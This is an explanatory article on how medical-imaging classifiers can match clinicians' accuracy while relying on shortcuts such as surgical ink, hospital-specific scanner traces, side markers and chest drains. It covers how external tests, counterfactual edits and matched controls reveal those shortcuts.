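# When medical-imaging models reach expert answers by non-expert routes

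## Matching clinicians' accuracy by a different route

Some medical-imaging models, which diagnose disease from X-rays, scans or photographs, match trained clinicians on narrow tasks. Some of those rely on things in the picture that no clinician would accept as evidence, such as the violet ink dermatologists often use to mark a suspicious mole before cutting it out. In 2018 researchers photographed the same skin lesions with and without ink and ran both sets through a melanoma detector that had European approval as a medical device. The share of harmless moles that the model correctly identified as harmless fell from 84% without ink to 46% with it, according to *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019). The researchers suspected that melanomas in the training images had been marked with ink more often than harmless moles.

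A cue is any property of an image that changes a model's output. A route is the set of cues that a reader or model uses to reach a diagnosis from an image, along with how those cues are combined. A route mismatch occurs when a model gives the expert's answer but relies on different cues. Mismatches are easy to miss because the usual tests score only the answers.

### How developers train and score a model

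To train an image classifier, developers collect images, attach a known diagnosis (the label) to each, and feed them to a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations governed by millions of adjustable numbers. For every image, the network outputs a probability for each diagnosis. A formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the label, and an optimisation procedure shifts the adjustable numbers slightly to reduce the loss. After many passes through the collection, the outputs fit the labels well. Nobody specifies which part of the image matters, and using any cue that helps predict the label will lower the loss.

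Developers then test the network on images kept out of training. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears. Both depend on the threshold, the probability above which the output counts as positive. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers vary it from 0 to 1, plot the sensitivity and specificity at each setting, and measure the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC equals the chance that the model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

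A model with a high AUC can still make many errors at its working threshold. The ink lowered the melanoma detector's AUC only from 0.969 to 0.922, because it raised the scores of both moles and melanomas and left their order mostly intact. But at the working threshold, the detector now classified more than half of the harmless moles as suspicious.

The source of the held-out images also matters. An internal test uses new images from the training hospitals, and an external test uses images from other hospitals. External tests usually involve some distribution shift, meaning that the patients, the equipment or the links between cues and disease differ from those in the training data.

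### Claims of clinician-level accuracy

The best-known claim of parity comes from Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017). In *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, they took a network already trained to classify 1.28 million everyday photographs and trained it further on about 127,000 skin images. For each of three tasks, at least 21 dermatologists viewed held-out images with biopsy-proven diagnoses, 376 in all, and said whether they would biopsy or treat each lesion or reassure the patient. Each dermatologist's sensitivity and specificity gave a single point on a graph, while varying the network's decision threshold traced a curve. Most of the points fell below the curve, and the area under the curve (AUC) was above 0.91 on every task.

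The set-up had limits that later studies shared. The team split one pool of images into training and test sets, keeping pictures of the same lesion on the same side of the split. This was still an internal test, and *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* lists it as one. *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* points out that outsiders could not reproduce the result because the team had not released its data. Esteva and colleagues acknowledged that a dermatologist's diagnosis normally draws on more than the lesion alone.

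By 2026 the comparison had become harder for the models. Luc Thomas, a dermatologist in Lyon, told HMP Global Learning Network, in *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, that most earlier contests had been somewhat unfair to the humans because they did not resemble a real consultation. Thomas's group responded with Anriot, Yan and colleagues' *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (2026), which used 1,117 cases like those seen in everyday practice, including rare and atypical tumours. The 652 physicians read random sets of 100 cases. The models were an older convolutional neural network (the standard image-reading design of the 2010s) and two versions of PanDerm, a foundation model (a large network trained on a broad mass of images before being adapted to a task). Physicians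 and models chose among nine diagnostic categories.

| Reader or model | Mean accuracy, nine categories |
|---|---|
| Physicians with more than 10 years' experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic image only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with clinical photographs and patient data | 66.3% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with less than 1 year's experience | 59.1% |
| Older convolutional network | 56.7% |

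The best model matched dermatologists with 3 to 10 years' experience and was slightly behind the most experienced. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports that, on the simpler question of whether a lesion was benign or malignant, the model had an AUC of 0.91, against 0.78 for the physicians' consensus, and a specificity of 94%, against 65%. The experts still had the highest sensitivity for cancer. Whether a model has reached parity depends on the question, the clinicians it is compared with and the threshold.

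The table shows that extra information made the model worse, which looks odd. *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (Dermatology Times, 2026) reports that the researchers partly attribute this to a distribution shift, because the clinical photographs in the test were more complex than those in the model's training data.

Some claims that AI models match radiologists rest on external tests. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) describes a prostate cancer model trained on 18,471 MRI scans and tested on three outside groups of patients. Its AUC ranged from 0.84 to 0.89, and its developers judged it comparable to standard radiology readings. But at one high-specificity threshold, the model found about 26% more high-grade cancers than the radiologists in one screening group and more than doubled unnecessary biopsies.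 In the other screening group, it found about as many cancers as the radiologists and cut unnecessary biopsies by over 19%.

General-purpose vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, are further behind on difficult cases. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), a set of 50 hard cases, radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and the best model 30%. A 2026 successor with 200 cases also scores how well a reader's confidence matches the facts. Radiologists earned 988.7 of 2,000 points and the best of 16 models earned 758, as The Decoder reported in *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. The gap is proportionally much smaller in the newer edition, but the scoring changed, so the figures don't measure progress directly.

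None of these comparisons shows how the models reached their answers. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) warn against tacitly assuming that human-like performance implies a human-like strategy. They give the example of laboratory rats that seemed to tell apart the colours of a maze's walls, despite rats' poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint.

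### What the expert looks at

A radiologist who suspects pneumonia searches a chest X-ray for consolidation, a patch of lung that looks white because fluid and inflammatory cells have replaced the air. Airways that still hold air may appear as dark branching lines inside the patch. If the patch lies against the heart or the diaphragm, it blurs an edge that is normally sharp, which helps show which lobe it is in. A collapsed lobe, a tumour or heart failure can also whiten the lung, and the radiologist often cannot tell the cause from the image alone. So the radiologist also wants to know the patient's age, whether they have a fever, and what earlier X-rays showed.

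Dermatologists check for melanoma with a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier that reveals structure just below the skin's surface. They look for an atypical pigment network (a mesh of brown lines of uneven thickness and spacing), irregular dots or streaks, a blue-white haze, and colours and structures that differ from one side of the lesion to the other. Named findings such as these and consolidation are expert concepts.

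Dermatologists may also consider sun damage and other pigmented spots on the surrounding skin, and they feel the lesion to estimate its thickness, according to *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*. *Machine Learning and Its Application in Skin Cancer* describes a study by Haenssle and colleagues in which 58 dermatologists received clinical information and photographs in addition to the dermoscopic image. Their median specificity rose from 71.3% to 75.7%, and their sensitivity rose from 86.6% to 88.9%, though the change in sensitivity was small enough to be chance. Cues from outside the lesion can therefore be legitimate, but a model may lack the clinician's reason for thinking that they bear on the disease.

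### Cues outside the expert's route

Models use four kinds of cues that experts do not. Acquisition cues come from how someone made the image, such as the scanner, the projection, a text marker or the patient's positioning. Care-process cues come from how staff treated or triaged the patient, such as a chest drain, surgical ink or a portable scan. Patient traits include age, sex and race, which a model may infer from the image alone. The fourth kind is real signs of disease that clinicians have not named.

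There are many examples of the first three. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists cases involving the hospital where a chest X-ray was taken, the maker of an MRI scanner, skin markings, chest drains and the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray. It also cites its authors' finding that Alzheimer's classifiers exploited patients' sex and race, through traces in brain scans that people cannot interpret by eye.

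A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the data at hand but is not evidence of the disease, so it can fail on other data. Acquisition cues are the clearest examples, and they usually become predictive through a confounder, a variable linked to both the image's appearance and the diagnosis. If one hospital treats sicker patients and uses an unusual scanner, the traces that scanner leaves in its images will predict illness even though they are unrelated to the disease itself. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) describes shortcut learning in the same causal terms, as a model picking up a correlation created by a confounder and missing the mechanism behind the disease.

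Care-process cues are more awkward because they often carry medical information. A chest drain is a good sign that a patient has, or recently had, a collapsed lung, because a doctor has already made the diagnosis. A model that relies on drains will therefore look accurate on hospital archives but be of little help with untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis. Ink may cause the same problem wherever doctors tend to outline the lesions that worry them most, since the model's output would then reflect a doctor's earlier suspicion.

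Whether a model can properly use a patient trait such as age depends on why that trait predicts disease. Melanoma is more common in older people, so a clinician is right to consider age, and a model that infers age may be right to use it too. The model goes wrong if age predicts disease in its training data only because of who happened to get a scan. A clinician who doesn't know that the model has already factored in age may also count it a second time.

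Signs of disease that clinicians have not named are not errors, and some have proved medically real. Geirhos and colleagues note that agreement with the human decision rule is not always the goal, and that in medicine people may want to improve on human performance. A mismatch between a model's route and a clinician's is therefore a reason to investigate, but not in itself a fault. It is also unsafe to remove every hospital-specific signal. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cautions that scanner, protocol and workflow can be associated with disease severity and how the patient was referred, as well as with artefacts.

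### Why training favours the easy cue

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated shortcut learning by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned location rather than shape. At least three rules would have solved the original problem: shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). No test on pictures with the original layout can show which of these rules a network has learned.

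Scores on an ordinary held-out test in medicine don't show how a model reaches its answers. Suppose a clinic marks 90% of its melanomas and 10% of its harmless moles with ink before photographing them. The rule "ink means melanoma" then has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on the training images, and about the same on held-out images from that clinic, because the same staff marked those too. A model that reads the pigment network and reaches the same two figures can't be distinguished from the ink rule by score, and a larger held-out set from that clinic would only make the estimates more precise. At a clinic that photographs lesions before marking them, the ink rule would miss every melanoma.

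Networks learn shortcuts partly because they are easy to pick up. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They built artificial data with two cues. The core cue matched the label 90% of the time. The shortcut had a stronger signal but was no more reliable, and usually less so. They probed each trained network with 900 combinations of the two cues and measured how closely its answers followed one or the other. They then subtracted the reliance that a statistically optimal classifier would show, because the cues were correlated and even an ideal learner would rely on the shortcut to some extent.

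The networks relied more on the less reliable cue when its signal was strong enough. This tendency was stronger in deeper networks and almost absent in purely linear models. It also appeared when a standard image network had to classify scenes by the colours of a circle and a square. The network relied more on the larger shape even when that shape's colour was the poorer guide. By that logic, a network would be more likely to rely on a scanner's characteristic grain, which covers the entire image, than on a faint patch in one lobe of a lung.

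*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compares, layer by layer, a network trained on ordinary chest X-rays with one trained on X-rays containing a planted cue that always accompanied the disease. The researchers suggest that a cue spread across the image consists of low-level features that a network can pick out with very little processing, unlike a cue confined to one spot. The usual training loss adds to the problem because, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, it encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. Timing may also matter. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) links the rule a network learns to how reliable each cue is early in training.

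A given model will not necessarily rely on shortcuts. Müller and Berens found that how much models relied on them depended on how confounded the training data were. If a scanner images sick and healthy patients in equal proportion, knowing that an image came from that scanner does not help a model predict disease.

### Encoded and used

A model can also encode information that it doesn't use in its diagnosis. Information is encoded if it can be read from the model's internal features, the numbers that the network computes on the way to an answer. It is used if changing it changes the diagnosis. The usual test for encoding is to train a small second classifier on those features and see whether it can identify, for example, the hospital an image came from. If it can, the information is encoded, but the diagnosis may not depend on it.

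*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* reports an experiment by Zhang on UNI, a foundation model for pathology (the study of tissue under a microscope). A sample's hospital could be identified from UNI's features with an AUC of 0.948. After Zhang applied a mathematical filter that removed most of the hospital information, that AUC fell to 0.579, not far above guessing, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The features had encoded the hospital, but a good diagnosis did not need that information. This does not prove that a classifier built on the original features would have ignored the hospital, because a model can rely on a cue it doesn't need. To show that a model uses a cue, researchers have to change the cue and see whether the diagnosis changes.

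## Testing models at other hospitals

At another hospital, the scanners, the markers and the mix of patients all differ, but pneumonia still whitens the lung on an X-ray. A model that relied on cues specific to the first hospital should do worse there.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran this test on 158,323 frontal chest X-rays. They knew of no earlier study that had done so for radiology networks. The US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) supplied 112,120 images, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York 42,396, and a network run by Indiana University 3,807. The researchers trained the same type of network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images, and on both. They tested each version on X-rays of new patients from the two training hospitals and on the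 Indiana images, which they had not used to train any of the pneumonia models.

| Trained on | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both, mixed | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The pooled model's score fell from 0.931 on new images from its own two hospitals to 0.815 on images from Indiana. With the threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, it correctly cleared 71% of the patients without pneumonia at those two hospitals but only 23% at Indiana.

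The pooled model scored lower at Indiana than on its internal test mainly because the internal test overstated how well it could distinguish patients with pneumonia from those without it within any one hospital. The model scored 0.931 on that test, which mixed Mount Sinai and NIH images, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, about the same as the models trained at just one of those hospitals. At Indiana it did better than either single-hospital model, though Indiana had just 39 pneumonia cases and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.745 to 0.885.

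### Ranking patients by hospital alone

The inflation comes from a difference in pneumonia rates. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH. Consider a rule that ignores the lungs entirely and gives every Mount Sinai image a higher score than every NIH image. To work out its AUC, take a random positive and a random negative, and count a tie as half:

1. Mount Sinai has 14,515 positives and NIH has 1,353, which makes 15,868. Mount Sinai's share is 91.5%.
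2. Mount Sinai has 27,881 negatives and NIH has 110,767, which makes 138,648. NIH's share is 79.9%.
3. The rule ranks a pair correctly when the positive comes from Mount Sinai and the negative from NIH. The chance of that is 0.915 × 0.799 = 0.731.
4. The rule ties when both images come from the same hospital. The chance is 0.915 × 0.201 = 0.184 for Mount Sinai and 0.085 × 0.799 = 0.068 for NIH, or 0.252 together. Half of that is 0.126.
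5. In the remaining 1.7% of pairs the positive comes from NIH and the negative from Mount Sinai. The rule gets these wrong, so they add nothing.

The AUC is therefore 0.731 + 0.126 = 0.857. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they applied such a rule to their test set, whose proportions differ slightly. The rule scores higher than every single-hospital result in the table, although it can't tell a sick lung from a healthy one.

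The same shares give a rough idea of how the pooled model reached 0.931. Within one hospital, it ranked between 73% and 81% of pairs correctly, so to reach 0.931 overall it must have ranked Mount Sinai positives above NIH negatives at least 97% of the time. Some of those rankings may have been based on signs of pneumonia. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, and their pneumonias may have been easier to see.

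A network can tell the hospitals apart. When the researchers trained one to identify the source of an image, it was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. A metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right was an especially strong clue, but cropping it out would not have hidden the hospital. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 patches each, an average of 36 patches per image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

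### Changing the pneumonia rates

These findings show that the model could have used the hospital as a cue. To test whether models do this, Zech and colleagues drew five new sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied. They trained a new network on each set.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on both, mixed | AUC at Indiana |
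|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, knowing the hospital didn't help, and the network scored about the same at Indiana as on its own hospitals. As the rates moved apart, its score on its own hospitals rose and its Indiana score fell. By the arithmetic above, predicting from the hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.758 in the most unbalanced Mount Sinai set, higher than the 0.739 a network scored on the balanced set.

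This is the best evidence in the study because the hospitals, the type of network and the number of cases stayed the same, and the effect appeared whichever hospital had the extra pneumonia. The confidence intervals at Indiana are wide, roughly 0.09 either side, so the size of the loss there is uncertain. The gap between the internal and Indiana scores is clearer, and was statistically significant in all four unbalanced sets.

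Training and testing at a single hospital would not necessarily avoid the problem. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai was taken on an inpatient ward or in the emergency department. The researchers later looked through the images by hand and found out why this was so easy. The two areas used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so that air looked white. The emergency images also had distinctive text marking the side of the body and the use of a portable scanner. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8% in the emergency department, so these cues could have helped the pneumonia model, but the researchers did not show that it used them.

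### COVID-19 models with two separate sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams trained models on data with an even stronger confounder than a nearly thirtyfold difference in disease rates. They had few X-rays of infected patients, so they took positives from one collection and negatives from another. Any consistent difference between the collections then predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Joseph Janizek, who studied these models, described this to the University of Washington's Allen School as worst-case confounding, because a network can succeed by recognising which collection an X-ray came from, without learning anything about the disease.

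DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models of this kind. Developers had mostly published instructions rather than the trained networks, so the team made hundreds of variants, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Their first dataset was assembled in the usual way, with 408 positive X-rays from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 negatives from NIH. Their second looked cleaner because all the X-rays came from the Valencia region of Spain, but the 1,596 positives came from several hospitals and the 96,270 negatives came from one hospital and were collected in different years from the positives.

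Models trained on the first dataset did very well on new images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the second dataset, which was Spanish. The researchers expected models trained on the Spanish data to generalize better, but these also scored highly on test images from their own dataset and poorly on images from the first.

A drop like this could have had other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues checked several:

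- The network might have been too complex. A much simpler network and a logistic regression (a basic statistical classifier) showed the same gap.
- The models had learned to predict 14 other findings alongside COVID-19. Training them on COVID-19 alone did not help.
- The two datasets might have defined the disease differently. Images that people choose for a scientific paper probably show visible disease, whereas the Spanish positives had a positive laboratory test and might have had clear lungs. Counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 left the gap in place.

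### Finding the cues

The drop suggested that the models relied on shortcuts but didn't show which ones. So the researchers made saliency maps, which mark the regions of an image that most affected a model's output. Their method gradually blends a COVID-negative reference image into the image under study and adds up how strongly each pixel affects the output along the way. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters marking left and right, arrows that authors had drawn on published figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't routinely use any of these other features to look for COVID-19.

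Next they made counterfactual images, edited versions that show what change would alter a model's answer. They trained one network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positives, another to do the reverse, and two more to distinguish the edited images from real ones. Training penalized differences between an original image and the version produced by converting it to the other class and back, which kept the edits from replacing the whole picture. The edited images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they often also had new or missing side markers and altered borders. The original COVID-19 models usually put the edited images in the opposite class. This confirms that the edits covered most of what the models used, but it doesn't show how much the lungs and the markers each contributed, because they had changed together.

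DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays by hand. In one pair, they swapped the side markers of a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's odds more.

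They had also noticed that patients' shoulders sat at the top edge of positive images and slightly lower in negative ones. Moving the clavicles and shoulders of a negative X-ray up to the top corners raised the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 about 700-fold, again a larger increase than all but four of 1,000 random patches produced. These figures come from individual images, so they show that markers and positioning could affect the model's output, but not how often they determined it.

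If the separate sources caused the problem, a model trained on positives and negatives from the same hospitals should do better on outside images. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*. A model trained on COVIDx, a public collection, had an AUC of 1.00 on its own test images but only 0.57 to 0.61 on three outside collections. A model trained on a similar number of images from Henry Ford Health, where positives and negatives came from the same hospitals over the same months, scored 0.78 internally and 0.75 to 0.79 outside. Choosing between the two by internal score would therefore have favored the model that did worse on outside images.

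Zhang and colleagues also looked for cues that cropping can't remove. They took 46,894 normal X-rays, split them at random, changed the contrast or sharpness of one half, and trained networks to tell the halves apart. Although these networks had learned nothing about COVID-19, they separated COVIDx's positives from its negatives with AUCs of 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. On the three outside collections, their AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56, close to chance.

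### Other causes of a drop

Few external tests include that many checks, and a lower score at a new hospital does not by itself show that the model relied on a shortcut. The new hospital's labels may follow a different standard or be wrong, and then even a model that read every X-ray perfectly would lose marks. Zech and colleagues point out that Mount Sinai's images counted as positive whenever a radiologist raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. Software that extracts labels from written reports can also make mistakes. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a report that found nothing to suggest pneumonia but that the software had labelled as pneumonia.

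The patients may also be harder to diagnose. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad, 2026) measured this effect for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. It tested three medical vision-language models and a general-purpose one, which scored how well each image matched a written description of tuberculosis. Each model ranked the same 200 tuberculosis images first against images from 800 healthy people and then against images from 800 people with other illnesses. The AUC was between 0.075 and 0.306 lower with the second group. On another dataset, the three medical models ranked pneumonia and lung tumours above tuberculosis more often than not. A model that uses no scanner traces could therefore still perform much worse at a hospital where many patients have other illnesses.

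That kind of failure still matters to a doctor. It may be a different kind of route mismatch, since the models seem to have learned to recognize abnormal lungs more than tuberculosis, but it would need a different remedy.

Differences between test sets can also make a model look better than it is. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) compares results on a Spanish test set, in which 80% of the 305 images showed scoliosis, with results on a small, selected set from NIH. The two sets differed not only in hospital but also in disease rates, X-ray view, resolution and brightness, so the paper warns against concluding that images from other hospitals are intrinsically easier.

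### Shortcuts that travel

An external test can also miss a shortcut. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a model that infers sex from the X-ray will keep its advantage at the second hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise both sex and projection (whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or the reverse) on outside images as well as their own. The difference in shoulder position between positives and negatives also appeared in both of their datasets. They concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, because half of it disappeared on outside images and some of the rest could also come from shortcuts. That inference is reasonable, though they did not measure how much each cue contributed to the remaining performance.

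Care-process cues are particularly likely to work at other hospitals, because hospitals treat patients in similar ways. Zech and colleagues give the example of portable scanners, which staff everywhere use for sicker patients. A pneumonia model that relied on signs of a portable scan might pass repeated tests at new hospitals. Detecting this reliance requires a different test design, such as matching patients on care-process variables, as researchers have done for hip fractures.

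### The gap in newer models

Most published models lose less performance at outside hospitals than the COVID-19 models did. A 2022 systematic review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, could compare internal and external results in 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average, and the changes ranged from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss. In 60 of the studies, the drop was 10% or less. A 2025 review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, covered six newer studies and again found mostly small losses, such as a fall in AUC from 0.95 to 0.91 for a prostate MRI system.

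Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2026), in *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, ran a better-controlled comparison. They trained modern networks to recognise seven chest X-ray labels using images from one Boston hospital, then tested them on images from NIH and Stanford. They tested networks trained at NIH or Stanford on the same images and labels, so harder cases can't explain the difference in performance. At the higher of two image resolutions, the Boston networks' AUCs were only 0.009 to 0.027 lower than those of the locally trained networks. The best Boston network scored 0.783 at NIH, against 0.793 for its counterpart trained there, and 0.807 at Stanford, against 0.833.

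Better networks may explain part of the result, but the study design probably matters more. When every training image comes from one hospital, learning to identify the hospital can't help a network predict the diagnosis. The Boston networks also had about twice as many training images as the NIH ones, which may have made the gap look smaller. And all three collections mix front-to-back and back-to-front X-rays, so a network could have used projection as a shortcut in any of them.

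Rafferty and Rajan got very different results with two of the same collections. They trained seven networks on the Boston images and tested them on Stanford's, and the AUCs ranged from 0.498 to 0.582, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues reached about 0.80 when they trained and tested on images from the same two hospitals in the same order. Much of the discrepancy must therefore come from how the researchers selected the images, prepared them and trained the networks. A single external result, good or bad, is weak evidence about how medical-imaging models in general perform at other hospitals.

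Large drops in performance still occur. In the tuberculosis study, Akhtar and colleagues also trained a conventional classifier, which had an AUC of 0.999 on held-out images from its own dataset and 0.629 on each of two outside datasets. Removing images that might have appeared in more than one dataset narrowed the gap but did not close it. The researchers did not identify the cues responsible.

In a recent breast-screening study, as with COVID-19, an image's origin could reveal its label. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier trained on data from a Canadian screening programme in which only 1.29% of 5,997 cases were suspicious. Its AUC was 0.737. The researchers then added abnormal mammograms from two other collections to the training data, hoping that more positives would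 help, and kept the Canadian test set fixed. The AUC fell to between 0.620 and 0.644. They had put every image through the same processing, cropped it to the breast and removed labels and markers, but a classifier could still tell the three collections apart almost perfectly. Every added image was abnormal, so a model could label it correctly in training just by recognising that it came from another collection. This didn't help on the test set, where all the images were Canadian. The added cases were also more obvious than those found in screening, which may account for part of the loss.

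## Matching patients and splitting test sets by hidden features

To catch a shortcut that works at every hospital, such as signs of a portable scan, researchers can change which patients are in the test without changing the model. They can choose controls (patients without the disease) who resemble the diseased patients on a suspected confounder, or split the test set by that confounder and score the model on each part.

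Suppose 80% of patients with a disease had a portable scan, and only 20% of patients without it did. If a model detects only whether a scan is portable, it correctly ranks 64% of pairs of one patient with the disease and one without, and ties on 32%. Ties count as half, so its AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. If researchers pick new controls, 80% of whom also had a portable scan, the same model's AUC drops to 0.50. A model that relies on the lungs should keep most of its score.

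### Hip fractures at Mount Sinai

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues collected 23,602 hip X-rays of 9,024 patients at Mount Sinai. About 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. The team also gathered five patient variables (age, sex, body mass index, and whether the patient reported pain or a recent fall) and 14 hospital variables, such as the scanner model, the department and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority.

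The researchers passed the images through a network already trained on everyday photographs and fitted simple classifiers to its output. These classifiers predicted fracture and all 19 other variables better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer, 0.79 for priority orders and 0.78 for fracture. Hospital variables known when the X-ray was taken predicted fracture better than the image did, with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve the prediction.

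The test set held 207 X-rays with fractures. The researchers matched each one with the most similar X-ray without a fracture, never using the same match twice. They measured similarity by combining the differences across all the chosen variables, and they repeated the matching with longer and longer lists of variables.

| Controls | Fracture AUC |
|---|---|
| All test images without a fracture | 0.78 |
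| Random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient traits | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient traits and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The 95% confidence interval for the last figure runs from 0.46 to 0.58, so the model may have done no better than chance. Only the controls changed between rows, so a model that could detect fractures should still have ranked broken hips above unbroken ones, however similar the patients were. Badgeley and colleagues concluded that their model had predicted fracture indirectly, through the variables associated with it, a dependence that matching on age and sex alone would not have revealed.

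Their model was weak, though. They shrank each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels and summarised the network's output in ten numbers. The model of scanner predicted eight of those numbers better than any other recorded variable did. A classifier with such inputs was unlikely to detect a thin crack in a bone, and it had only 572 fracture images to learn from. The researchers chose this set-up to compare many models quickly. Their result shows how well a model can perform without detecting fractures, but it is poor evidence of how often well-built models do this.

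### A fracture model that kept its score

The same paper contains a counter-example. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching on a hip-fracture model that Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide, Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 with both random and fully matched controls.

This test was easier to pass, because the Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on and hospital variables were less strongly linked to fracture there. But the Adelaide model was almost certainly detecting fractures, since confounders are unlikely to explain so high a score. At Mount Sinai, where those links were stronger, a model given the image and all the patient and hospital variables reached only 0.91.

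Gale and colleagues had about twice as many training images, and 12% of them showed fractures. All their patients came from an emergency department, and the labels had been partly checked by hand. They used one network to find the hip joint and crop the image around it, and a second to read the crop at 1024 × 1024 pixels. Cropping removes any scanner marks near the edges, while the higher resolution preserves fine detail in the bone. Because the two projects differed in all these ways, comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

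A model can score well after matching and still do badly on some kinds of case. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) split the Adelaide results by type of fracture. The model caught 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Subtle fractures are hard for people too, so this gap looks like ordinary difficulty. Hidden stratification is the more general problem that a diagnosis can contain unlabelled subgroups on which a model does much worse than its average.

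### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

The best-known hidden subgroup is patients with an untreated pneumothorax. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air getting between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a plastic tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray.

While reviewing the errors of a network trained on the NIH chest X-rays, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The team then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as drained or undrained, and 80% were drained. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one. The overall figure therefore mostly reflected performance on patients whose doctors had already made the diagnosis. According to the paper, an untreated pneumothorax can kill, whereas a treated one is usually benign.

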